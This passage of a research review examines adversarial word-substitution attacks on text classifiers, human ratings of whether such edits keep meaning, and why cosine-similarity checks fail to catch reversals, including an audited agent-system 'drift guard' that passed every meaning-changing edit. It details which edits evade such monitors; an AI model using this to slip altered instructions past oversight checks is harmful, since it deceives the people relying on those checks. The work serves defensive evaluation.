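| Short film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Entailment (SNLI) | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Entailment (MNLI) | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The raw success rate fell by between 71 and 88 percentage points. Readers also found TFAdjusted's edits harder to spot, and their accuracy in the real-or-altered test dropped to 58.8%. The word threshold caused most of the fall in success. TFAdjusted succeeded on 53% to 87% of texts, depending on the dataset, when the word threshold was removed, and on 23% to 45% when the sentence threshold was removed. Removing the grammar check raised the success rate by less than two points.

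Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, object that thresholds chosen from average ratings also exclude acceptable replacements with lower scores. TFAdjusted may therefore fail on a review that has a good adversarial edit at a word cosine of 0.8. Its success rate is more like a cautious estimate of how often valid edits exist, so it does not show that more than 70% of TextFooler's edits were invalid.

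TFAdjusted also has a weakness. It allows only edits in which LanguageTool finds no new errors, but the tool misses many. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form in 1,039 news texts, and LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors per text. They also found that different forms of the same word tend to have closer vectors than true synonyms do, so a strict word threshold favours edits such as "film" to "films". Such edits usually keep the meaning, but when they break the grammar, TFAdjusted tests whether a classifier handles bad grammar as much as whether it recognises synonyms.

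Morris and colleagues also added each attack's edits to BERT's training data. TextFooler's 7,382 edits lowered accuracy on ordinary film reviews, while TFAdjusted's 825 raised it slightly. This could be because many of TextFooler's edits no longer fitted their labels, or because there were far more of them. Neither set made the model noticeably more robust.

### From single words to whole texts

Hauser and colleagues had people judge one replacement at a time. They ran four attacks on BERT classifiers of news and business reviews. For each attack, crowd workers rated 100 word pairs without context and another 100 replacements shown within a window of 11 words. For the replacements in context, workers rated their agreement with the statement "In general, the change preserves the meaning of the text fragment" on a scale from 1 to 7. A replacement counted as valid if its average rating was at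 least 5, "Somewhat Agree".

| Attack | Source of replacements | Average rating in context | Replacements rated above 5 | Estimated share of valid attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 3.47 | 24% | About 4% |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | 2.70 | 13% | Slightly below 4% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's predictions | 2.55 | 7% | Below 2% |
| BAE | BERT's predictions | 1.85 | 3% | About 1% |

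BAE had the worst ratings although it had the strictest sentence threshold of the four, a USE cosine of 0.936. BERT-Attack required only 0.2.

The last column is the source of the paper's best-known claim, that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning. Nobody rated the complete texts. Hauser and colleagues calculated the figures from the ratings of single replacements:

P(valid attack) = Σᵢ p(i) vⁱ

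Here p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, and v is the share of replacements that readers accept. With v = 0.24, the chance that an edit is valid is 24% if it changes one word, 6% if it changes two, and 1.4% if it changes three.

Requiring every replacement to be valid is a very demanding standard for heavily edited texts. TextFooler changes about nine words in an average news item, according to Chiang and Lee. Even if readers accepted 90% of replacements, only 0.9⁹, or 39%, of nine-word edits would count as valid. Yet a reader might well think a news item with one slightly wrong word still has the same meaning.

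The formula also treats the replacements in a text as independent. If 24% of texts contained only good replacements and the other 76% only bad ones, v would still be 0.24, but 24% of the attacks would be valid, however many words they changed. Real texts probably fall between these two cases, since some topics have many more interchangeable words than others. Hauser and colleagues argue that their estimate is, if anything, too generous, because several acceptable changes can add up to an unacceptable one. They may be right, but only ratings of whole texts could settle the question.

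The ratings of single replacements are much stronger evidence, and they roughly agree with a test that used a dictionary instead of readers. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 replacements that PWWS made in 4,140 news texts. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet but ignores which sense of a word the text uses. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" fits, but "urge" belongs to a different sense of "recommend". Only about 20% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, and 75% belonged to another sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word.

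The other sources of candidates did no better. Among the 30 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted vectors, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 were synonyms in another sense. For BERT's predictions of a hidden word, the averages were 0.08 and 0.36. These figures probably understate the number of usable replacements, because a program guessed the sense of each word and WordNet doesn't list every good substitute. Still, the dictionary figure of 20% and the readers' figure of 13% both suggest that most of PWWS's replacements are poor.

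Requiring a minimum similarity between each word and its replacement prevents many attacks from succeeding. When Hauser and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, PWWS's success rate on news fell from 65% to 16%, BERT-Attack's from 79% to 21% and BAE's from 14% to 0.3%. TextFooler already had this requirement, but its success rate fell from 85% to 52% after the researchers trained the classifier on texts with random replacements of similar words. This suggests that many of the original errors came from unfamiliar wording that the classifier could learn to handle with a little extra training.

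### Keeping the label while losing the meaning

For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy surveyed 378 adults about nine word-replacement attacks on sentiment classifiers. About half of the participants came from a crowdsourcing site, and the others responded to advertisements, for instance on university networks. The texts were reviews of up to 50 words. Participants first labelled some texts as positive or negative without seeing another version for comparison. Later they saw other edited texts beside the originals and answered "Does the adversarial text preserve the meaning of the original text?" on a scale from 1 (no) to 4 (yes).

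| Attack | Correct label | Meaning rating (1–4) | Suspected of being computer-altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneticAttack, faster version | 84.2% | 2.67 | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov (2018) | 86.8% | 2.09 | 63.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 2.11 | 60.3% |
| Unedited reviews | 88.8% | not applicable | 21.4% |

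Participants gave 28% of the edited reviews the wrong label, but they mislabelled 11% of the unedited ones too. The attacks therefore account for about 17 percentage points. For TextFooler the gap was only 3 points and was not statistically significant. With about 210 judgements per attack, the survey could not have detected a very small effect.

Participants labelled reviews edited by the Kuleshov attack almost as accurately as unedited ones, but gave them a below-average score for keeping the original meaning. Accurate labelling therefore doesn't show that an attack kept the meaning. BAE's texts aroused less suspicion than most, but participants could barely tell whether they were positive or negative.

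Dyrmishi and colleagues selected equal numbers of texts at each level of change, up to 40% of the words, so participants probably saw heavier edits than an attack would normally produce. Heavier edits had lower meaning ratings but did not lead to more wrong labels. The bias should therefore affect the third column of the table more than the second.

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) appears to contradict TextFooler's good result on labels. The researchers used 14 attack methods to build a difficult version of GLUE, a standard set of language tasks. Five trained crowd workers labelled each automatically generated example, and the researchers kept it only if at least four chose the original label. They report that around 90% of the generated examples changed the meaning or misled the annotators. TextFooler's success rate on short film reviews fell from 95% before filtering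 to 9% after.

However, most of the rejected examples never reached a reader. Automatic filters had already removed 60% to 80% of them, either because they changed more than 15% of the words or because they failed to fool two other models. An edit that fools only one model may still keep the meaning intact. Of the examples that people did read, 30% to 40% failed because the annotators disagreed and 20% to 30% because the majority chose a different label. If both figures refer to the same pool, 30% to 50% of the examples passed, which is still poor but several times better than 10%.

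### Is keeping the label enough?

A defender of these attacks could reply that only the label matters. If an edited review still reads as negative but the classifier calls it positive, the classifier is wrong, even if the edit replaced "film" with an odd word. The definition of an adversarial example used here supports this reply, since it requires only that the correct answer stay the same. On this view, most of TextFooler's edits to short reviews exposed real errors, and the estimate of 4% by Hauser and colleagues measures something other than classifier error.

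The reply is sound for counting errors in sentiment classification, but with only two labels, a confused reader will still be right half the time. If readers either recognise the sentiment or guess at random, 85.9% correct on TextFooler's edits means that they recognised it in 72% of them, compared with 78% of unedited reviews and only 11% of BAE's edits. A correct label from one reader, who may have guessed, is therefore weak evidence that the model made an error. This is a good reason to require agreement among several readers, as Wang and colleagues did for their benchmark.

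In other tasks, a change in meaning is more likely to change the correct output. Changing "Oregon" to "Quebec" would not affect whether a review is positive, but it changes the correct translation of a sentence and possibly the answer to a question. Preserving the label is also not enough for anyone who wants readers to receive a particular message. An email that passes the spam filter is useless to a spammer if it no longer tells the reader what to buy, even if it is still recognisably spam.

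For some tasks, requiring an attack to keep the correct label doesn't limit how it can change the text. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, ran TextFooler on a model that guesses the gender of a review's author. The author's gender stays the same however the text is changed, so even a string of random letters would keep the correct label. An attack on such a model is only interesting if it limits how much the meaning can change. Testers who claim that a model is sensitive to harmless rewording also need evidence that the meaning was kept, because correct labels alone can't show this.

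### New constraints from readers' ratings

Tonni and colleagues asked crowd workers how close TextFooler's edits were to the originals, from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different), with the changed words in colour. The average was 2.82 for 1,800 reviews from the website Trustpilot and 2.94 for 603 film reviews. Workers rated only 10% of the Trustpilot edits and 17% of the film review edits as very close.

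The researchers suspected that three kinds of change put readers off:

- The attack alters a name. In a sentence about importing cables "from the us and china", it replaced "china" with "porcelain".
- It uses the wrong grammatical form, such as "technician" for "technical".
- It brings in a foreign word, such as the French "lois" (laws) for "bill".

Edits with altered names had an average rating of 3.12, noticeably worse than the overall average. Edits with wrong forms averaged 2.84 and those with foreign words 2.78, neither noticeably different from the overall average. Together the three kinds explained only 0.4% of the variation in ratings, so most of what readers disliked had other causes, probably ordinary replacements with the wrong sense.

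Tonni and colleagues nevertheless added a constraint against each kind of change. One tool detects names of people, places and organisations, another checks that a replacement has a permitted grammatical form, and a third checks that the replacement is English. They applied the constraints to the 449 Trustpilot edits that readers had rated 4 or 5 and collected new ratings. The ratings improved for 247 of them, and the average for all 1,800 reviews fell from 2.82 to 2.54.

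That improvement is hard to interpret. The new average uses the constrained version only where it scored better and keeps the old version for the other 202 texts, so it could not have got worse. Most texts also had just one rating. If one person rates a text harshly, the next will probably be kinder, even if the text has not changed. Having new workers rate the same 449 unconstrained edits would have shown how much of the gain came from this effect. Protecting names is still a sensible rule, because a changed name usually changes the facts.

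### Why the results differ

All of these studies include TextFooler, so we can compare the methods on the same attack. The last column below converts each average to a scale from 0 (the worst possible answer) to 100 (the best).

| Study | What readers judged | Average | Converted to 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Meaning of the whole text, 1–5 | 3.28 | 57 |
| Hauser and colleagues | One replacement in an 11-word window, 1–7 | 3.47 | 41 |
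| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Meaning of the whole text, 1–4 | 2.47 | 49 |
| Tonni and colleagues, Trustpilot | Closeness of the whole text, 5–1 | 2.82 | 55 |
| Tonni and colleagues, film reviews | Closeness of the whole text, 5–1 | 2.94 | 52 |

The scales label their answers differently, so small gaps between the studies mean little. On average, readers in all four studies rated TextFooler's edits near the middle of the scale. The headline results differ mainly because of how the researchers then used the ratings. Morris and colleagues used a cut-off of 4 out of 5, which corresponds to 75, and the average edit falls below it. Hauser and colleagues used a cut-off of 5 out of 7, which corresponds to 67, but they required every replacement in a text to reach it, and almost no heavily edited text can meet that requirement.

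The lowest average comes from the study that showed people a single replacement with a few words around it. In a whole review, the unchanged words weaken the effect of a bad replacement, much as they do in a sentence embedding. Hauser and colleagues suspect that people who compare two long documents don't look closely at the details, and they recommend showing readers the changed passages. This makes ratings more sensitive to errors, but it can also make readers stricter than they would be in everyday use.

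Ratings of preserved meaning also vary with the readers' level of English. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, native speakers gave lower ratings than people with limited English, although level of English made no difference to how well people labelled the reviews. A panel of fluent readers would therefore probably judge a smaller share of edits valid than a mixed panel would.

Readers often disagree. Tonni and colleagues collected three ratings for each of 300 Trustpilot edits, and all three matched for only 7% of them. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, agreement on the labels of film reviews altered by TextFooler was 0.20 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For TextBugger, which mostly introduces misspellings, it was 0.50. Readers apparently find it easier to understand a misspelled word than to decide what a badly chosen synonym was supposed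 to mean. Given this much disagreement, differences of a few points between studies that collected one or two ratings per text mean little.

### Readers' judgements of attacks by language models

The word-replacement attacks in these studies date from 2021 or earlier, and language models now write far more fluent rewordings. These avoid the odd grammar that made TextFooler's edits easy to spot, but their fluency can also make a change of meaning harder to notice.

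Liang and colleagues had two annotators check SECA's AI judge. Of the rewordings the judge had accepted, one annotator rejected roughly a quarter and the other roughly a third. Both annotators had at least an undergraduate education in science or engineering and could look things up, which helps with exam questions. But the published accuracy and precision figures are consistent with a sample of only 52 pairs, of which the judge accepted 31. With so few pairs, the true share of valid rewordings among those the judge accepts could be from about 50% to nearly 90%.

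The two annotators agreed fairly well with the judge overall, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement between two raters) of 0.74 for one and 0.63 for the other. Since the judge's only errors were wrong acceptances, a tester could have people read only the rewordings it accepts.

*Q-FAKER* (2025) uses a language model to write adversarial text without querying the target model. Four people judged the text's correct label (for example, whether it is toxic), how well it preserved the original meaning, and whether it read as if a person had written it. The paper reports that the attack preserved the meaning and made the text more natural. Four raters are too few for a precise estimate, but asking about each quality separately is the right design for text this fluent. A rewritten insult can be natural and still toxic but make a different accusation from the original, and only the question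 about meaning would reveal that.

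## Why can two texts with opposite meanings have a high cosine similarity?

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured a cosine similarity of 0.9608 between the embeddings of "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" and the same sentence with "Administer" as its first word. The two sentences have opposite meanings, but a score that high would pass most of the thresholds in published attacks. The score is high partly because of how people write reversals and paraphrases, and partly because of how developers train and grade encoders.

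### One changed word, or nearly all of them

People can usually reverse a statement by adding or swapping a word, but restating it in different words means replacing almost all of them. Frias measured word overlap as the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in at least one. In the audit's texts, reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements about 0.06. An encoder that responds strongly to shared wording will therefore tend to place the reversal closer to the original than the restatement.

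*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives the example of two headlines, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which human raters gave a similarity of 0.96 out of 1. The headlines share five of their ten distinct words, whereas the first headline and a copy with "not" added share seven of eight. Eight of nine encoders gave the negated copy a higher similarity to the first headline than they gave the paraphrase, and the ninth scored the two equally. One of the eight, gte-base, gave the negated copy 0.94 and the paraphrase 0.82.

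That example is worse than average. Cao negated the first sentence of many such pairs and checked whether the encoders placed the original sentence closer to its negation or to its partner. For pairs that people had rated 0.8 or higher, the partner was closer 77% of the time. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer 52% of the time. So adding "not" changes a sentence's embedding, but only about as much as the differences between two roughly equivalent sentences do.

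The effect is stronger in long sentences, where one word has less influence. Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, edited a 44-word sentence from US regulations stating that additional funding "may be available" for grants. Under SONAR, the autoencoder that SPARTA searches, the original had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a version that said "may very well be available" and 0.98 with one that said "may not be available". This is one example, and the first edit adds two words while the second adds one, but it shows how an attack could reverse the message while staying close to the original in SONAR's space. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compared negated sentences with noisy copies of the originals and found that some encoders put the negations closer to the originals. Its method also became worse at telling the two groups apart as the sentences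 got longer.

### What encoders learn from their training

Antonyms get similar word vectors because they appear in the same contexts, and sentence encoders have the same problem. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* points out that BERT was trained largely to predict hidden words, and USE partly to predict a sentence from its neighbours. "Good" and "bad" can replace the same hidden word, and a sentence with either word can appear between the same neighbours.

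Developers usually train newer encoders on pairs of related texts, such as a title and its article or a question and a passage that answers it. The encoder learns to place the texts in each pair close together. Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, argues that "this film is superb" and "this film is dreadful" would make a nearly ideal pair for this training, because they have the same topic, structure and style. The training therefore does little to separate them.

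The standard sentence-similarity scale that researchers use to grade encoders has a similar bias. When the scale is converted to run from 0 to 1, a score of 0 means different topics, 0.2 means the same topic but not equivalent, 0.6 means roughly equivalent with some important information different or missing, and 1 means completely equivalent. Cao observes that these levels depend mainly on topic and leave out negation. A rater could defend either 0.2 or 0.6 for "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white". An encoder can therefore agree well with human ratings and still give contradictory sentences a fairly high score.

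### Sentiment is in the embedding but hardly affects the cosine

Moghadasi tested eleven encoders from 2021 to 2026 on sentences from film reviews. A linear classifier trained on the embeddings could tell positive sentences from negative ones with up to 91.3% accuracy. But the average cosine similarity between two sentences with the same sentiment was only 0.003 to 0.064 higher than between two with opposite sentiments. Newer and larger encoders made the classifier more accurate but did not reliably increase this difference.

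The information is present, but it takes up a small part of the embedding. In the four encoders for which Moghadasi gives figures, the direction that separates positive from negative accounted for 2.4% to 6.7% of the variation between embeddings. A simplified case shows why so small a share can be enough for a classifier and too little for a similarity threshold. Suppose two reviews of the same film have the embeddings (0.98, 0.2) and (0.98, −0.2), where the second number represents sentiment and the first represents everything else. Both vectors have a length of 1 (up to rounding), and their cosine is

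0.98² − 0.2² ≈ 0.92

A classifier that uses only the sign of the second number is always correct, yet the two reviews count as equivalent under a cosine threshold of 0.9. The sentiment entries would have to grow to ±0.5 for the cosine to fall to 0.5.

This matters because the attacks described here most often target sentiment classifiers, and sentiment has little effect on the proxy model's cosine. If an edit turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one, a good classifier will change its answer while the cosine stays high. The attack then counts as a success even though the classifier's new answer is correct.

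The small margins are not conclusive on their own. In three encoders that Moghadasi tested on other attributes, the margin for the topic of a news item was also only 0.02 to 0.08, although encoders are supposed to capture topic best. Ranking film-review sentences by their cosine with a given sentence provides better evidence. If the cosine reflected sentiment well, sentences with the same sentiment as the given one would come first. The encoders scored 54% to 74% on this test, where a random order would score about 50%. Their cosines reflected sentiment to some extent, but most of the encoders ranked the sentences poorly.

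Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, tested the cosine measure by comparing different embeddings of the same sentence, including the average of its token embeddings and the embedding of a special token that represents the whole sentence. In the model Electra, these two embeddings were almost at right angles, yet classifiers trained on them did about equally well on average in tests of word forms, syntax and semantics. In RoBERTa, the two were close together, but performance differed considerably. Closeness was therefore a poor guide to what linguistic information the embeddings contained. This result applies only indirectly to attacks, which compare two different texts and normally use an encoder trained for similarity.

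### Separating wording from meaning

Comparing a negation with a paraphrase mixes two differences, because the negation has the opposite meaning and also shares more words with the original. A poor result could mean that the encoder misses the reversal, or that it detects the reversal but gives more weight to the shared words. Frias separated these explanations with a two-by-two design in which every original text has four variants. For the instruction "Withhold the drug if the patient has a fever", they could look like this:

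| | Shares most words | Shares almost no words |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Withhold the medicine if the patient has a fever | Anyone running a temperature must not receive this medication |
| Opposite decision | Administer the drug if the patient has a fever | Anyone running a temperature must receive this medication |

Both variants in the left column have a word overlap of 0.78 with the original, so a difference in their cosines can't come from the number of shared words. Frias generated the variants in the final set rather than writing them by hand, and matched the overlap without using any encoder. The set covers the tasks of deciding whether two hypotheses are the same and deciding whether a constraint survives a rewrite. Each task has ten originals, which gives ten pairs per cell and 80 in total. Frias tested nine configurations of seven encoders.

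The main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (called AUC earlier). Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen pair with the same decision has a higher cosine than a randomly chosen pair with opposite decisions. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means every pair with opposite decisions has a higher cosine than every pair with the same decision.

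| Comparison | Encoders | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals that share most words against restatements that share few | All nine configurations | 0.000–0.040 |
| Same against opposite decisions, within each level of overlap | All nine configurations | 0.440–0.815 |
| Reversals against paraphrases, both with an overlap of about 0.72 | The two best encoders, bge and mxbai | 0.79–0.90 |

The first row shows the comparison that people get when they collect natural examples, where every encoder appears to do worse than chance. With overlap held constant, the results range from chance to fairly good. In the direct comparison of reversals and paraphrases, bge reached 0.900 on hypotheses and 0.790 on constraints, and mxbai reached 0.895 and 0.820.

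Frias made the same mistake before correcting it. In an early comparison, reversing a text's meaning moved its embedding less than restating the text did in all 180 cases, but the restatements shared far fewer words with the originals. When word overlap was held constant, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. Good encoders do respond to a reversal, so the common belief that embeddings cannot represent negation is too strong. But a large change in wording can easily outweigh that response.

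This makes a fixed threshold unreliable. The best threshold for pairs with high overlap differed from the best one for pairs with low overlap by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.26. Frias tested five thresholds between 0.30 and 0.95, taken from existing software and a vendor's advice, and scored them by balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful pairs that a check accepts and the share of reversals it rejects, so a check that accepts everything scores 0.5. Across all encoders, thresholds and tasks, the highest balanced accuracy was 0.700 and the median was 0.525.

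A cosine threshold may work better for attacks that replace single words than these figures suggest. Their candidates all share most words with the original, so overlap varies little, and a tester could choose a strong encoder and set the threshold for that level of overlap. A single threshold is much less suitable for attacks that rewrite whole sentences, because their outputs range from light edits to complete restatements.

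### A deployed check that approved every edit

The audit also tested a working "drift guard", which is meant to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction in an AI agent system no longer means the same thing. The guard compares embeddings from the encoder nomic-embed-text-v1.5, cut to 256 numbers, and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 edits that changed the meaning, including the change from "withhold" to "administer", and it raised no alarm for any of them.

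The count alone mainly shows that the threshold was far too low. The 56 edits had cosines from 0.832 to 0.9997, so none came near the 0.60 threshold. The guard also accepted all 15 faithful rewrites, so it accepted everything. More seriously, no other threshold would have worked well. Even with a threshold chosen on the test data, balanced accuracy stayed below 0.58. In the two-by-two test, this configuration had an AUROC of 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other, about the same as guessing.

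Some kinds of edit had a lower AUROC against the faithful rewrites than negation did. Negation had an AUROC of 0.433 on edits from the project itself and 0.442 on edits from a separate writing session. Weakening an obligation, such as changing "must" to "should", had AUROCs of 0.000 and 0.125, and changing a quantity or unit had 0.160 and 0.067. An attack that avoids negation can therefore still change what a text requires, and such edits may be even harder to detect with a cosine threshold.

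LlamaIndex, a library for building applications on language models, had a similar problem. One of its components accepts an answer as correct if its cosine similarity to a reference answer is at least 0.8. On Frias's texts, it accepted 42.5% to 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the encoder. Frias examined four software components, and none of their test suites contained a pair of texts with similar wording and opposite decisions, so the developers' tests could not have revealed the fault.

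Frias then tried to repair the drift guard. Replacing its encoder with mxbai, one of the two best in the two-by-two test, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.485 on the project's edits and 0.433 on the separately written ones. The second repair combined the cosine with word overlap so that the check could allow for shared wording. Frias had predicted that it would pass, but it reached 0.750 on the project's edits and only 0.533 on the others. The faithful rewrites had overlaps from 0.11 to 0.50 in the first set and from 0.06 to 0.79 in the second, so a rule fitted to the relation between wording and meaning in the first set did not work on the second. An entailment model also did little better than guessing on the second set.

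The audit has only ten pairs in each cell, so most results for a single encoder are compatible with chance, and even bge's 0.900 has a confidence interval from 0.73 to 1.00. One model generated the pairs, mostly as short instructions about software or clinical work, and one annotator labelled them. Frias audited only one deployed system from end to end, and the separately written edits came from an isolated session, not from an independent person. The first row of the AUROC table is the firmest result because the effect is large and appears in every configuration. The exact ranking of the encoders is much less certain.

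### Teaching encoders about negation

Developers can train an encoder to distinguish a sentence from its negation. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, had GPT-3.5 write four negated and two hedged versions of each of 31,000 sentences. They trained the encoder MPNet to place each sentence close to its hedged versions and far from its negated ones. The table shows cosine similarities with "Global warming is real" before and after this training.

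| What the other sentence claims | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Warming is a hoax | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| The evidence for warming is too weak | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Warming is beyond doubt | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Before the training, the contradiction scored higher than the emphatic agreement. Afterwards, a threshold of 0.8 would separate them.

Truong and colleagues also used NevIR, a search test in which two queries differ by a negation and each has its own correct document. A model passes only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries. Random guessing would pass 25% of the time, but MPNet passed only 8.1% of the time, probably because it often ranked the same document first for both queries. The training raised MPNet's pass rate to 40.6%, which still leaves most pairs wrong. Performance on ordinary search tasks fell from 43.1 to 35.8, and agreement with human similarity ratings fell from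 80.3 to 77.5. The loss in search matters less for an attack, because an attack uses the encoder only to compare an edit with its original.

The treatment of hedges is a bigger problem for attacks, because the training moves "I will probably go to school" towards "I will go to school", although the first makes a weaker claim. Frias found that weakened obligations were among the hardest edits to detect, and this training could make similar edits harder to detect. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) trains on five kinds of rule-based changes, including antonyms and an inserted "not", which it describes as the most challenging. It tests with the same five rules, so success on that test would not show that the encoder can handle other ways of reversing a text's meaning.

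Cao's method leaves the encoder unchanged and gives more weight to the entries of the embedding that help detect negation. A cosine is a sum of one term per entry, so the method can measure each entry's contribution. For a text, its paraphrase and its negation, let vₖ be entry k's term in the cosine with the paraphrase minus its term in the cosine with the negation. The method averages vₖ over many examples, divides by the largest average to get v̄ₖ, and sets the weight to

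wₖ = exp(a v̄ₖ) / Σᵢ exp(a v̄ᵢ)

The setting a controls how strongly the method favours useful entries. With a = 2, an entry with v̄ₖ = 1 gets about 7.4 times the weight of an entry with v̄ₖ = 0.

On sentences with a simple "not", the weights raised the share of correct choices between paraphrase and negation from 77% to 82%, averaged over eight encoders. Agreement with human similarity ratings fell by about one point, a small but consistent sign that those ratings depend on something other than attention to negation. Cao also used a harder test, in which the model must choose the correct paraphrase from three candidates. This test mixes negations with antonyms, so two reversals can cancel out. Without the weights, the encoders averaged 59%. Weights learned from 200 examples of the same kind raised this average to 74%, while weights learned from simple negations raised it by only 2.4 points.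 Like the repair that combined cosine with word overlap, this one worked best on data similar to its training examples.

A classifier can also replace the similarity threshold for individual words. Tosun and Ezerceli (2026) report in *Beyond Cosine Similarity* that raising the threshold often failed to keep antonyms out of groups of Turkish synonyms. They trained a model on 843,000 labelled pairs to distinguish synonyms, antonyms and words that merely belong to the same category. Its macro-F1, which averages a score for missed cases and false alarms over the three classes, was 90%. A word-replacement attack could filter its candidates with such a model, but the model would not catch an inserted "not" or a word with the wrong sense for the context.

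### An encoder designed for adversarial attacks

Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov built the Semantics-Preserving-Encoder (SPE) to serve as a proxy model, and described it in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*. SPE averages the vectors that seven small classifiers produce for a text. The classifiers are trained on labelled data for tasks such as sentiment, emotion, entailment and grammar. A classifier that has to label "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" differently will tend to give them different vectors. SPE gives the pair a cosine similarity of 0.63, whereas USE gives 0.90.

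The researchers ran TextFooler with three similarity models. Five people with excellent English then judged 100 successful edits for each combination of model and dataset. An edit counted as valid if its average rating was at least 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 4. The table gives the raw success rate, followed by the estimated valid success rate.

| Texts | USE | BERTScore | SPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% → 20.4% | 64.2% → 18.6% | 68.3% → 30.7% |
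| Hate speech tweets | 69.1% → 27.0% | 65.8% → 37.5% | 65.6% → 45.9% |
| Short film reviews | 96.4% → 41.5% | 92.7% → 38.9% | 89.0% → 61.4% |
| Yelp business reviews | 90.5% → 7.2% | 89.8% → 7.2% | 87.4% → 36.7% |

SPE had the highest valid success rate on all four datasets. Its raw success rate was only 3 to 7 points below USE's, so it did not improve the edits just by rejecting nearly every edit. Even so, readers rejected more than half of its successful edits on Yelp reviews and offensive tweets. The cut-off was also lenient, at the midpoint of the scale, while Morris and colleagues set theirs at the equivalent of three-quarters of the way up.

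The Yelp result is by far the largest gain, but also the least convincing. One of SPE's seven classifiers was trained on Yelp reviews, and another on SST-2, whose sentences come from the same collection as the short film reviews. The researchers also chose the seven from more than 40 candidates by testing them on Morris and colleagues' collection of edited film and business reviews. The tweets are therefore a fairer test, and on them SPE's valid success rate was 1.5 to 1.7 times that of USE.

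A proxy trained on sentiment labels is partly a second sentiment classifier. It can reject edits that change a review from favourable to unfavourable, which ordinary cosines often miss, but it is less likely to reject edits that change the meaning but not the sentiment. For example, SPE gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so tasty" a cosine of 0.95, although people rarely describe films as tasty. Such a high score may be acceptable in an attack on a sentiment classifier, but it is a weakness in translation or question answering.

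## Which checks catch what cosine similarity misses, and what happens to success rates?

Cosine similarity can miss a reversal of meaning, so in their study of unfaithful answers, Sharma and colleagues used an AI judge for the final check on meaning. One of their attacks, adapted from a gradient method called GCG, tries up to 64 candidates in each of up to 100 steps, or up to 6,400 rewordings of one question. The encoder filters all of these, and the judge checks only the search's final result.

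The judge can still reject a rewording that changes the question if the encoder passes it, but it can't recover a faithful rewording that the encoder has discarded. This seems to favour a loose cosine threshold followed by a strict judge, although Sharma and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.99 after testing looser ones.

### What each check asks

An entailment check asks whether someone who accepts one text must also accept the other. It often uses an entailment model, a classifier trained on labelled sentence pairs, and works in three steps:

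1. Give the model the original as the premise and the edited text as the conclusion. The model estimates how likely it is that the conclusion follows, contradicts the premise, or does neither.
2. Swap the two texts and repeat.
3. Accept the edit only if "follows" is the most likely answer both times.

Suppose an edit shortens "The bank raised its rate to 4% in May" to "The bank raised its rate in May". The short version follows from the long one but not the reverse, so a check that requires both directions rejects the edit. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't show that one text says less than the other.

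Questions are neither true nor false, so entailment between them needs a different definition. A natural one is that one question entails another if every complete answer to the first also answers the second. Sharma and colleagues leave the decision to an AI judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. They give it both questions, tell it to imagine being an expert in their field, and ask whether the questions are semantically equivalent. The conditions are close to the five that SECA's judge applies, including entailment in both directions and the same correct answer, but technical terms must also keep their meaning. For example, the prompt says that a question about percentage shares is not equivalent to one about ratios. The judge replies with true or false and a brief explanation.

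This prompt has some weaknesses. It doesn't give the judge the passage or the correct answer to the original question, which SECA's judge does receive, so the judge has no reference for deciding whether the correct answer has changed. The prompt also allows new information if it is important to the question, which conflicts with requiring entailment in both directions. Finally, the reply format puts the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation can't improve the verdict.

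### Success rates after the second check

Sharma and colleagues attacked five open models with one to eight billion parameters and five closed models, including three from the GPT-5 family. All ten are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. The questions came from FailSafeQA (company filings), ANAH-v2 (varied topics) and FaithEval (deliberately false passages). The table gives valid success rates, averaged over the five models in each group.

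| Attack | Models | FailSafeQA | ANAH-v2 | FaithEval |
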